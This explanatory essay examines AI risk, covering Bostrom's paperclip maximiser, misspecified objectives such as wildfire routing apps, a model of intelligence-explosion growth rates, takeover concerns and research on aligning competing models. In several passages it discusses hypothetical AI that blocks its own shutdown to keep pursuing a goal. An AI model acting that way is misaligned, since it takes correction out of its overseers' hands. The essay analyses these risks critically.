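A highly intelligent machine would not be dangerous if it used its intelligence for what people wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment describes a superintelligent system that doesn't. Its designers tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires more metal and factories so that it can make more paperclips, and it prevents anyone from switching it off because it couldn't make any while off. Eventually it uses up materials that people need to live. The system would presumably understand that nobody had meant this, but it would still pursue the objective it was given.

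### Empty roads

Co-liberative Computing's summary of "Risky Business" connects this fear to the navigation apps that sent drivers toward the 2017 wildfires. Both involve the value alignment problem, which is how to get a system to pursue what people want, including what they did not think to specify.

A navigation app collects its users' positions and looks for the quickest route. On most days that is all a driver wants. Suppose that during the fires a crowded road to safety took 40 minutes and an empty road past the flames took 15. The app would recommend the empty road, because its objective function measured only travel time. The fire had emptied that road, so the danger improved the route's score. No driver had asked the app to avoid burning hillsides, because that requirement seemed too obvious to state.

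A programmer can exclude roads near a reported fire, but the app might then direct people into a flood or a chemical spill until somebody excluded those as well. Kearns and Roth's usual remedy, defining a value and constraining the algorithm to respect it, works for harms that someone has thought of. Value alignment also has to cover harms nobody has anticipated. Kearns described a mild version of this problem in his 2025 essay for Amazon Science. A traveler may recognize a good fare on sight but can't rely on an AI agent to "know a bargain when it sees one". Kearns doubted that machine learning alone would solve this, because one person's habits provide too little data.

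The wildfire example supports only one part of Bostrom's story, that a system can cause harm by competently pursuing an incomplete objective. But a driver could see the smoke and turn around, the companies could change their software, and the apps did nothing to stop them. The paperclip machine is a catastrophe because nobody can correct it. The intelligence explosion is the usual explanation of how a machine would get that far ahead of people.

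### How quickly could improvement feed on itself?

Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how much each gain in capability helps with the next one. A simple equation illustrates this (it is not from the book). Let I be the capability of AI systems, starting at 1, and let it grow each year at the rate

dI/dt = 0.1 × I^r.

Capability initially grows by 10% a year whatever the exponent r is, but r determines how it grows afterwards. A system four times as capable improves twice as fast if r is 1/2 and sixteen times as fast if r is 2. After t years, capability is (1 + 0.05t)² for r = 1/2, e^(0.1t) for r = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for r = 2.

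| r | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 180 years |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 46 years |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | infinite | 9.9 years |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the r = 2 curve would bend when the machines ran short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. The important question is how far they would get before then. The first column is more worrying in practice, because someone who measured progress for a year could hardly tell the three cases apart.

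Skeptics think r is probably low. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so research effort grows in proportion to I, but each further gain gets harder in proportion to I^β. Progress is then proportional to I/I^β, so r = 1 − β. If gains get any harder (β > 0), r is below 1, which rules out the singularity. Gains plausibly do get harder, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. For decades, chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Some steps also depend on factories and experiments that extra intelligence can't speed up much.

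However, research effort could grow faster than capability. A smarter system might also be cheaper to run, so its owner could run more copies. If effort grew as I² and β were 1/2, r would be 1.5 and capability would reach infinity in 20 years. Diminishing returns don't guarantee slow progress. With r = 1/2 but a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.1, capability would reach 36 after ten years. With r = 1.1 and the original coefficient, however, capability would take a century to reach infinity.

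Much of the danger doesn't depend on a literal singularity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues for preparing now and lists problems besides an AI takeover. They include a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, new weapons such as drone swarms, and how the law should treat the rights of digital beings. A large but finite jump in capability could raise any of these problems.

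The argument therefore shows that an explosion is possible under some assumptions about r, but nobody knows r well enough to say how likely it is. Kearns and Roth seem to reach a similar conclusion in their chapter. According to Co-liberative Computing, they explore whether exponential progress is likely and stress the importance of addressing the risks early.

### "Not fearful of the singularity"

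Kearns sounded more relaxed when he promoted the book. He joked that the singularity was too faint to see on his slide, referring to how little researchers knew, not how likely it was. He was more direct a month later, in December 2019, when he told Carnegie Council, "Aaron and I are not fearful of the singularity," and added that they did not expect robots to become "our overlords". He reasoned that people design algorithms and remain in control of them, even if they don't always understand everything the algorithms do.

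This is compatible with the chapter's advice, since people can take precautions against something they don't expect to happen. But the reason Kearns gave is weak. In his own mortgage example, the engineers designed every step and still had to run the model to find out whether it discriminated. Designing the learning algorithm did not give them control over the model. Good's argument also starts from machines taking over the design work, and the fact that people designed algorithms in 2019 doesn't show that they always will.

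A stronger version of Kearns's point is that an intelligence explosion would require many human decisions. Someone has to pay for the chips, assign AI systems to the research and give them access to the results, and at each stage someone could refuse. That is a source of safety, provided people notice the danger in time and competitors don't press ahead. But it offers little protection if the people in control use superintelligence to seize power, as Forethought worries they might.

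### The case for present harms first

Someone can take all this seriously and still work on today's algorithms first. A health care model that underestimates the severity of disadvantaged patients' illnesses is hurting people now, and researchers know how to measure the error and reduce it. In 2019 it was much less clear what experiment would make a superintelligent system safer, so a computer scientist with a year to spend could reasonably expect to do more good by working on the health care model. Some of the work also helps with both problems, since a lender needs to know what its model does to applicants before relying on it, and a lab needs to know what its model will do before letting it help build the next one. If superintelligence is far off, researchers may also benefit from waiting until they can study systems closer to it.

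The objection is that this ordering depends on a forecast. Suppose it would take 15 years of research to make superintelligent AI safe. Researchers can wait until 2045 to begin if such AI arrives in 2060, but they should have begun in 2020 if it arrives in 2035. Someone who in 2020 gave the early date a one-in-ten chance and chose to wait was accepting a one-in-ten chance of starting too late. Waiting might still have been right for one researcher with a talent for fairness problems, but it would have been a bad choice for the whole field.

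Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes one reason to think general intelligence is far off. Some researchers doubt that current machine learning can reach it without other approaches, and they point to weaknesses in long-term planning and reasoning, continual learning, memory and interaction with the physical world. These doubts justify waiting only as long as the weaknesses remain, and Kearns and Roth have seen one of them diminish in their own field.

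### Writing proofs with AI

In the summer of 2025, Kearns and Roth used AI agents to write a 50-page mathematical paper in three weeks, which they estimate would normally have taken months. The paper, *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), is about a network of learning agents that share a data set but see different parts of it. Kearns and Roth already had the outline of the proofs. They told the AI, for instance, that error can only fall along a chain of agents, so a long enough chain should contain an agent that comes close to the best linear model. The AI turned such sketches into formal definitions, theorems and proofs. It also proved a useful lemma they hadn't known about.

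It also made odd mistakes. It kept proposing to return to a finished part of the project after they had repeatedly told it not to, and it could get stuck for hours trying to print which pass of a loop was running. Its proofs were right perhaps three-quarters of the time. That is very useful to an expert who checks each step, but without one, errors accumulate quickly. If a result needed ten lemmas, each with an independent 75% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 6% of the time, compared with about 90% if each had a 99% chance. A fairly modest gain in reliability can therefore greatly extend how long an AI system can work unsupervised.

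The parts of research that people still do also limit the speedup. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a paper ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace. The paper then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is finished about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speedup could not exceed five times. Kearns and Roth wrote in March 2026 that the models could not yet identify which results were interesting, so choosing problems remained a human job. But they also reported that AI had contributed crucial ideas to their more recent papers. The maximum speedup rises as AI takes over more of the work.

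None of this measures r, because an intelligence explosion needs AI that improves AI, and the theorems did not improve the model that helped prove them. Kearns and Roth drew no conclusion about superintelligence, and the problems they discussed were near-term: how students will develop judgment if AI does their exercises, and how reviewers will cope with a flood of polished but poor papers. They had seen more change in a year than in the previous decade, and the only thing they would confidently predict about future research was that it would be "different". The essay is about mathematics, so it doesn't show that either has changed his mind about the singularity. Still, people who can't predict their own field two years ahead have little basis for confidence that superintelligence is far away.

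### Roth on misaligned models

Roth has since worked on value alignment directly, without Kearns. The proof by Collina and colleagues about competing, misaligned models requires some weighted mix of the goals of the models' providers to come close to the user's own. In symbols, the condition is

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a that the user might take and every state of the world y. Here u is the value of the outcome to the user, U₁ to Uₖ are its values to the providers, the weights w cannot be negative, and c is a constant.

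The paper's example is a doctor whose AI advisers favor their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are three advisers, and each adds 0.3 to the value of any treatment that uses its sponsor's drug. Their average adds 0.1 to every drug, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would, although no single adviser does. But if the best treatment is no drug, the average is still biased toward prescribing one. Mixing the advisers' goals can cancel biases in different directions, but not a bias they all share.

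In one version of the game, the user tries every model and then picks the best. In equilibrium, she ends up at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her. If she were further below, any provider could get her to choose its model by offering the one that is best for her. No provider gains by doing this in equilibrium, so each likes the current outcome at least as much. But a mix of their preferences matches hers to within ε, so she can't be losing more than 2ε. If ε is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 0.06.

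The researchers also tested whether suitable mixes exist. They reworded a prompt 100 times to imitate imperfect attempts at alignment and had a language model rate movies under each version. The best weighted mix of these ratings had about 75% less squared error against average human ratings than the best single version did. On 1,000 moral scenarios the reduction was about 52%, but the target there was another prompt's answers, not human judgments. On movies, a plain average did worse than the best single version, so the improvement depended on how the versions were weighted.

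These results help more with the biased drug adviser than with the paperclip machine. The theory assumes that the user reasons perfectly, that the providers reach equilibrium, and that the AI models affect the world only through the user's decision. It does not cover a system that acts on its own or resists being switched off, and an aversion to being switched off could be the kind of bias that all the models share. The researchers call their analysis "highly stylized". Kearns's reassurance in 2019 depended on the designers being human, but the researchers allow that the designers in their game could be AI systems, and note that AI already plays a limited part in training AI.
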